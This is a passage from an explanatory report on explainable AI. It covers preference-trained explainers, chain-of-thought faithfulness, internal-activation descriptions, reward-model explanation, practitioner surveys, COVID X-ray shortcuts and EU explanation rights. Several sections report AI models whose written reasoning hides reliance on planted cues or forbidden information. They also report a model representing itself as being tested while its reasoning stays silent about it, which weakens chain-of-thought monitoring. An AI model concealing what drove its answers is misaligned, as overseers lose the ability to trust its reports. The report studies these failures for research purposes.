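P(raters choose u over v) = σ(r(u) − r(v)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

If u scores 2 higher than v, for example, raters should choose it 88% of the time. Finally, the developer trains the explainer to produce high-scoring explanations, with a penalty of strength β that keeps it close to its original behaviour. The ideal result produces each explanation with a probability proportional to

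original probability · exp(r/β)

This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A common shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the explainer directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Suppose an explainer for the classifier that recognises dogs by the lawn marks the lawn half the time and the dog half the time. Raters who don't know that the classifier relies on the lawn choose the dog 88% of the time. With β = 1, training copies this preference, raising the odds in favour of the dog to e², about 7 to 1. With β = 0.5, it exaggerates the preference, raising the odds to e⁴, about 55 to 1. The faithful explanation then appears less than 2% of the time, although raters chose it 12% of the time.

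In the study by Bhusal and colleagues, most of the students who compared real heatmaps preferred the smoothest ones, although the deletion scores hardly differed. This suggests that an explainer trained on these choices would learn to produce smooth maps.

Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, did train an explainer for image classifiers on preferences. Each explanation is a short list of claims from a fixed vocabulary, such as medical findings that are present or absent in an X-ray. A second network, the listener, sees only the claims and guesses the classifier's output. The program ranks candidate explanations by

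fidelity + α · (probability that the listener guesses the output)

The method turns the ranking into pairs, trains the explainer on them with DPO, retrains the listener and repeats. During training, simulated listeners with different tastes and levels of technical knowledge replaced people. Teneggi and colleagues report that the explanations came to match these tastes better and helped human readers in a separate study.

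"Fidelity" here differs from faithfulness. It is the share of claims that are true of the picture, with less weight on claims that something is absent. For the dog on the lawn, "floppy ears" and "wet nose" would get the full fidelity score and let the listener guess "dog", whether the classifier relied on the ears or on the grass.

An explainer can also learn from preferences how a particular person explains things. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trains a language model to prefer one annotator's written reasons to another annotator's reasons for the same label. The rejected reasons aren't wrong, and the comparison doesn't involve any classifier's computation, so it contains information only about the two people.

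### Does approval reward plausibility?

The main objection to training on ratings is that raters see the explanation but not the model's computation, so they can judge only how plausible the explanation is. Training then makes explanations more convincing but possibly less faithful to the computation.

Whether raters can see the computation depends on the set-up. Participants in Lage and colleagues' study could see the whole decision tree. Raters of a neural network's explanations can't follow its calculations, but a developer could show them how removing the marked feature changed the output.

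In the experiments with readers, people's ratings of explanations were a poor guide to whether they could predict the model's behaviour. These results give little support for relying on raters who see only the explanation to favour faithful ones, though they might if faithful explanations also tended to look better.

The last step, from approval to training, needs its own evidence, because an explainer might not learn to mislead. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested this step on language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In one setting, the prompt contained a maths problem, its solution and an instruction not to use the solution. In the other, the model had to fill in a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about a profession named in the sentence. An existing reward model, standing in for human raters, scored up to 16 responses per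 prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. To measure how much the model relied on the solution or the profession, they replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word.

| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct answers | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Maths: gain from having the solution | 18.8 points | 15.0 points |
| Maths: reasoning mentions the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
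| Pronouns: stereotyped answers | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Pronouns: increase due to the profession | 7.6 points | 20.9 points |
| Pronouns: reasoning mentions the profession's influence | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The maths result supports the objection less than the rise in accuracy suggests. Accuracy rose even more without the solution, so selection did not make the answers depend more on it. Most of the dependence remained, and the rare admissions became slightly rarer. The pronoun result supports the objection better, because the profession's effect nearly tripled while mentions of it rose by only 7 points. Training with DPO had similar effects. In seven of eight comparisons, reliance on the forbidden information increased, while acknowledgment of it increased less or fell.

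In these settings the reward model gave lower scores to responses that openly mentioned the forbidden information, so it penalized accurate accounts of the reasoning as well as favoring plausible text. Human raters who enforce the same instruction could create the same incentive, but the experiment didn't include any. To reduce misleading explanations, Ferreira and colleagues give the reward model information about whether replacing the solution or the profession changes the answer. It can then lower the score of a response whose reasoning hides this dependence, and they report that misleading explanations became less frequent.

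### Scoring explanations by what they predict

A more general remedy is to test whether an explanation helps people predict the model, rather than whether they like it. Chen and colleagues proposed this in 2023 under the name counterfactual simulatability. It is a form of forward simulation in which the predictor reads an explanation of one answer and then predicts the model's answer to a changed input. If sand replaces the grass in a picture of a dog on a lawn, the predictor should expect the score for "dog" to drop if the explanation marked the lawn, but to change little if it marked the dog. Running the classifier on the new picture shows whether the prediction was correct.

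A predictor may also be right without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore measures how much adding the explanation improves accuracy, as Hase and Bansal did in their counterfactual test. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes the same comparison with both people and language models as predictors.

The score doesn't depend on whether the model behaves well. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This policy would be poor, but an accurate explanation of it would be very useful to someone monitoring the model. The paper proposes using such scores as a training objective. As with infidelity, the score depends on which changes the tester tries, and an explanation can predict the effects of those changes well but fail on others.

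### When a chain of thought is an explanation

A language model can write reasons after its answer, or it can write out steps towards the answer first, which is called a chain of thought. Neither kind of text necessarily explains the model. For example, "Canberra is the capital because parliament sits there" is an argument that the answer is correct, rather than an explanation of why the model gave it. A written reason explains the model only if it implies something about what the model would have done under different conditions, for instance that it would have given a different answer if a sentence in the prompt had been different.

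A chain of thought is more likely to explain an answer than a reason added later, because the model computes its answer partly from that text. But the prompt also influences the answer directly, as well as which reasons the model writes, so the text can contribute to the answer and still leave out what decided it. Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to this in 2023 by planting cues in prompts, such as a suggested answer. They found that models changed their answers and justified the new ones by using evidence selectively, without mentioning the cue. Most later tests follow this design. If removing the cue changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the cue.

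In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) turned the test into a training method. They add a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second language model, the simulator, reads the first model's reasoning and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model has up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful version more likely and the original less likely.

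On logic questions, before training, the simulator detected only 12% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms still below 3%. In one example, a user described eating her husband's doughnut and added that she thought it was no big deal. The original reasoning never mentioned her opinion as an influence. After training, the model still deferred to her, but its reasoning contained an argument for the opposite answer, followed by a statement that the response would change to match her view.

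The benefit was much smaller for changes other than planted cues. Hase and Potts had a language model write related questions, for example by turning "most" into "least", and trained separate models on these. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points, and on two of four datasets this gain came from more predictable answers, not better reasoning. Training on one kind of change didn't help with the other. The benefit was also small for cues against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. A score that combines detections and false alarms rose from 53% to 57% for these cues, but from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. The training seems to have taught the models mainly to report one familiar kind of influence.

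Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for influences that nobody had planted. Their program searches a model's responses to real users' prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but the code could return numbers larger than "max". When the program renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

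The researchers then trained two language models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially on new cases and on planted cues, which the training hadn't included. On new cases they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the same conversation. To test whether a model has special access to its own workings, the researchers paired the smaller of these models with a third, Llama-3.1-8B, and trained each on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did. The training had apparently taught the models how such models tend to behave, which another model could learn equally well.

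Training on full written explanations gave mixed results. In the larger of the first two models, accuracy at attributing answers to planted cues rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model didn't improve. On the natural cases, the trained explanations helped weak simulators and misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A developer who used a weak simulator to score explanations could therefore reward misleading ones.

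### Putting internal activity into words

If a chain of thought leaves out an influence, the network's internal activity may still contain a trace of it. Researchers increasingly need evidence beyond the chain of thought. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

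Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe a language model's internal activity in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns the list of numbers at a point in the network into a text description, and another tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Reinforcement learning improves both until the reconstruction is close. No human rates the descriptions, so this training can't reward them for appealing to a rater. But it doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness either, since a phrase may help the second model reconstruct the numbers for reasons that have little to do with what a person would take it to mean.

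The descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they contained signs that the model represented its situation as a test when its written reasoning didn't mention this. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions indicated this in more than 5% of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, while in most of them the written reasoning hardly ever did. Nobody knows the true rate, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods.

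Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools help predict behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Opus could also use one of three tools up to five times: a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions, and the result was the same when models from OpenAI or Google replaced Opus. Three of the four researchers had helped develop the natural language autoencoder, so the negative finding is unlikely to come from hostility to that method.

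The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly included the cause in only 0.6% of cases. This may explain why similar tools had done well in earlier tests, in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal or secret and asked an auditor to find it. In those tests, the secret appears in the model's internal activity but not in the prompt. With ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually in the prompt, and it is difficult to tell which part mattered. The negative result is therefore only indirect evidence about hidden test awareness, where no simple edit to the prompt can establish the right answer.

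Lindsey's assessment fits this mixed record. Anthropic's team finds it workable to translate internal activity into text and already bases some production monitors on this method, but doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### Explaining what the ratings taught

RLHF also produces a reward model, which itself needs explaining. The model learns from many human choices to give each answer a single score, but nobody specifies which qualities it should count. It may have learnt to favour accurate answers, or long and flattering ones.

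*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's scores. The explainer reads two responses and proposes behaviours that might have earned one of them the higher score. A program tests each proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Proposals that pass both tests become the preferred examples for DPO, and an equal number of the others become the rejected examples. The feedback comes from the reward model under study instead of human raters, so a proposal is not rewarded just for sounding right.

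For one reward model and a small explainer, training raised the share of proposals that passed both tests from 32% to 48%, and accuracy in predicting which response the reward model favoured from 74% to 92%. GPT-4o, which had written the explainer's first training examples, reached 36% and 75%. Across three reward models and three explainers, only 38–48% of proposals passed after training. Passing doesn't prove that a proposal is right, because a rewrite can change more than the intended behaviour, and removing almost anything from a good response may make it worse. Edits that add or remove an unrelated behaviour would be a useful comparison.

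He and colleagues also used the explanations to repair reward models. They picked out behaviours that seemed unrelated to quality, added them to responses that people had rejected, and retrained the reward model to keep preferring the better response. They report that this made the models harder to exploit.

Another approach traces a bad response back to the human choices behind it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, describe each response by a list of features φ, taken from the reward model's last layer before the score. Each human choice then corresponds to a difference, the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The method looks for a small set of choices, as close as possible to the response, whose differences average to the response's own features:

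φ(response) = Σ ωi · (φ(preferred i) − φ(rejected i)), where the weights ωi are positive and sum to 1

Suppose a response scores 0.3 for politeness and 0.7 for length. In one comparison, people chose the politer response, with a difference of (1, 0), and in another they chose the longer one, with a difference of (0, 1). The method gives these comparisons weights of 0.3 and 0.7, so that the weighted average of their differences matches the response's features. If the reward model multiplies politeness by 1 and length by 2, the response's score is 0.3·1 + 0.7·2 = 1.7. The method traces most of this score, 1.4, to the comparison in which people chose the longer response. When no weighted average matches the features exactly, the method uses the closest one.

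The weights show which choices resemble the response, but they don't prove that those choices caused it. Other sets of choices may give the same average, and a reward model trained without the selected ones might have learnt the same preference from the rest. Liu and colleagues then make the reward model unlearn the selected choices and retrain the language model on the prompts that had produced bad responses, while keeping its other responses close to what they were. They report that this improved the language model. Unlearning an equal number of choices picked at random would show how much of the improvement depends on having found the right ones.

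## Surveys and case reports from practice

Outside experiments, people who use explanations rarely have a known correct answer to check them against. Surveys and interviews show how they manage without one, although the samples are small.

### What researchers publish and what practitioners check

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed both research papers and users. They selected 617 recent papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. By its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined explainability. Of all the papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study.

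To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 70% and 96%. The percentages are also based on claims, so they don't measure how good the faithfulness tests were. Only a quarter of the papers were mainly about post-hoc explanations, while half were about models designed to be interpretable. The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

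In the second part of the survey, 34 people who had used post-hoc explanations answered questions about a recent project. Of these, 70.6% had used attribution, using 16 techniques between them. The most common reasons for choosing a technique were that it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) and that it was popular (47.1%). Only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research. Respondents were also asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct, and could give several answers.

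| Check | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Comparison with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
| A quantitative measure | 35.3% |
| A user study | 11.8% |
| No check | 23.5% |

When asked about difficulties, 44.1% of respondents said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same share had trouble explaining the results to end users. Yet 76.5% said explanations had helped them at least moderately.

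The most common check is to compare an explanation with expert knowledge, which mainly measures whether the explanation is plausible. This could lead someone to reject an accurate map of the classifier that recognises dogs by the lawn, because it highlights the grass. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to answer, and that practitioners can be enthusiastic about tools they misunderstand. Only six of the 34 respondents worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence about practice in companies.

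Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers should put less effort into new methods and more into foundations. Under their checklist, a paper should define its goal, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that fits the goal, describe a real use, and test the explanations with the intended users. They also want researchers to show that an automated score predicts how well people perform a particular task before relying on it. Because 38.2% of respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their work, they want methods to specify what a user can change in response to an explanation and who has the authority to change it. For example, a doctor who spots a wrong reason may have no power to retrain the model.

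Moshkovitz and colleagues answer the objection that foundations can come later, as they did in deep learning, where working methods preceded theory. They reply that deep learning could measure its progress by rising accuracy, whereas explainability has no clear measure. Their survey supports this diagnosis better than it supports building foundations as the remedy, since people who choose a method because it is easy to install may not switch to one with better foundations.

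### When two methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attributions. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. To compare explanations, they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They rarely compared the numbers themselves, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values measure different things.

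The researchers turned these comparisons into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position in both. In the running example, the top two features are x3 then x2 for the gradient and x2 then x3 for Integrated Gradients, so feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0.

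Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods. One test used a network that predicted a defendant's official risk rating from seven features. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On a news classifier, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. For photographs, the results depended on whether the methods scored whole regions or pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

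Some of this disagreement is harmless. On the tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Each pair suits a different question, as the investment example showed, so a user who knows which question matters can rule out some methods before comparing results.

In practice, people mostly chose between explanations for reasons that didn't depend on how the network behaves. The researchers showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for the network's risk predictions. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in only 7.0%. They mostly cited a method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with their intuition (32%), or the custom of using LIME and SHAP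 for tabular data (23%). However, participants had no way to query the network, so the study couldn't show whether they would have done so at work.

The paper reports that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements by arbitrary rules of thumb or don't know how to resolve them, but this figure comes from only 14 people who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

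*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. Users would then see fewer conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, as the experiments on language models' internal features showed. A user who can rerun the model can learn more by changing the disputed feature, both alone and together with others.

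### Misread charts

A user can also misread an explanation that is correct. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP charts of a boosted decision tree model. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, so its charts show exactly what it computes.

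The researchers had tampered with the data, for example by replacing the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age. This made the predictions spike at 38, but only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One who used the readable model didn't know why age 38 had such a strong influence, but decided that it "makes sense" because the chart clearly showed it. Only one participant noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. On average, participants recognised 2.5 of six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

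Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score in a local explanation represented, and 54.6% didn't understand it at all. Some participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than the other participants, but rated it about as ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two thirds gave the models a favourable deployment rating.

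People with more experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the models. Users of the readable model read their charts more accurately than SHAP users did. But some of them also trusted the charts too readily, so replacing post-hoc explanations with readable models would not by itself prevent this error.

### Who sees explanations inside companies

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations. Where organisations used explanations, the main readers were the engineers who built the models, not the people affected by the decisions. Attribution was the most common technique, usually in the form of Shapley values. Organisations hesitated to show explanations to the public because they often conflicted with experts' views, took too long to compute, or risked revealing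 private data.

One company helped lenders explain their credit models. Before a launch, risk analysts reviewed the Shapley values to make sure that the model relied on the same features a person would. The company found LIME's explanations unintuitive. This may have been a problem with LIME, since its results vary between samples, but an explanation can also be unintuitive because it correctly shows a problem with the model, and analysts can't tell which is the case by intuition alone.

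Another company monitored drivers by video. Its engineers found that a detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. They could study the heatmaps for one video, but not for 100 million frames. Averaging the maps was meaningless because a given pixel shows different things in different frames.

These interviews are at least seven years old. In the 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, machine learning specialists were still the most common audience (61.8%), but half the respondents had also written for experts in other fields and 29.4% for non-experts.

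### Shortcuts in models for chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to show that such networks relied on features unrelated to the disease. Data on the new disease were scarce, and the way researchers had collected them made such shortcuts easy to learn. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the three worked, quotes Janizek as saying that a network could learn to recognise which dataset an image came from instead.

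The researchers also tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals, where the networks failed. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they looked for the shortcuts only after seeing accuracy drop in this test. The explanations therefore helped to diagnose a fault that ordinary testing had already revealed. DeGrave and colleagues warn, however, that testing on outside data isn't sufficient, because accuracy can stay high if a new hospital's X-rays contain the same shortcut.

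Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts* reports that several hospitals had installed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, though possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent.

A drop in accuracy at new hospitals confirms that a network relies on something that doesn't carry over to them, but not that a particular highlighted mark is responsible. To confirm that, researchers have to change the mark and run the network again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse watermark. Other reports on COVID-19 models don't include this test, so their evidence is only suggestive. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, a Grad-CAM map highlighted the letter "R", which marks the patient's right side. The letter may have been a clue because COVID-19 patients often lay face down, which affects where staff place it, or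 because hospitals in badly hit regions used machines that add it automatically. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, the maps highlighted the lower lungs but also monitor wires, tubes and written labels. The researchers call this only a possible sign of shortcuts. Their caution is sensible because maps in the planted-shortcut experiments also highlighted watermarks that carried no information about the class.

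A heatmap can also miss a shortcut that isn't confined to one area. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its settings, can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 data. These properties affect the whole image, so a heatmap has no particular region to mark.

### Legal duties to explain

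Only three of the 34 practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed gave regulatory compliance as a goal. For lenders, however, the law may be the main reason to explain a decision.

In the European Union, data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she later received indicated very good credit, although the assessment had classed her as not creditworthy.

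The EU Court of Justice held that a woman had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data in credit scoring. The explanation must be concise and intelligible enough for her to contest the decision, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every computational step is enough. The judges suggested that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficient. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, an authority or court weighs the competing interests, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports.

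The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a requirement, but even an exact attribution may not be enough to contest a decision. Suppose the running example is a risk score, and a lender refuses anyone who scores above 1.5. An applicant at (1, 1, 1) scores 2. The Shapley values for x1 and x3 are both 1/2, so a lender who reports them as percentages, as one company in Bhatt and colleagues' study did, would attribute 25% of the decision to each. Yet changing x3 to 0 lowers the score to 1 and reverses the refusal, while changing x1 to 0 leaves the score at 2. An applicant with limited time to dispute her records needs to know which change would reverse the decision. The lender can find out by rerunning the model with each value changed, which also gives the kind of information the judges suggested.

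Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems and seriously affect people. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. An attribution could help identify the main elements, but it can't describe the system's role, such as whether a loan officer reviewed the score or could overrule it.

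The date from which people can rely on Article 86 is less clear. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that recent amendments moved the obligations for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to December 2027. But *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, specifies that the delay concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so the original date may still apply to it. However, the rules that define high-risk systems are in the delayed Section 1, and without them it is uncertain which systems the right covers. An applicant can more safely assume that the right will be fully enforceable from 2 December 2027.

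A ranked list of attributions fits the format of the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants, but it can leave out the factors that would help the applicant most if corrected, as in the example by Shanklin and colleagues. A lender can check for such omissions by changing factors one at a time and in pairs, then rerunning the model that made the decision.

Under all of these duties, the company explains its own model, and Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that someone can build a model so that its explanations look innocuous. A regulator therefore needs some way to compare an explanation with the model's actual decisions. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert proposed that the company disclose the scores the same formula had produced over the six months before and after the woman's assessment, so that she could check whether the explanation was accurate.
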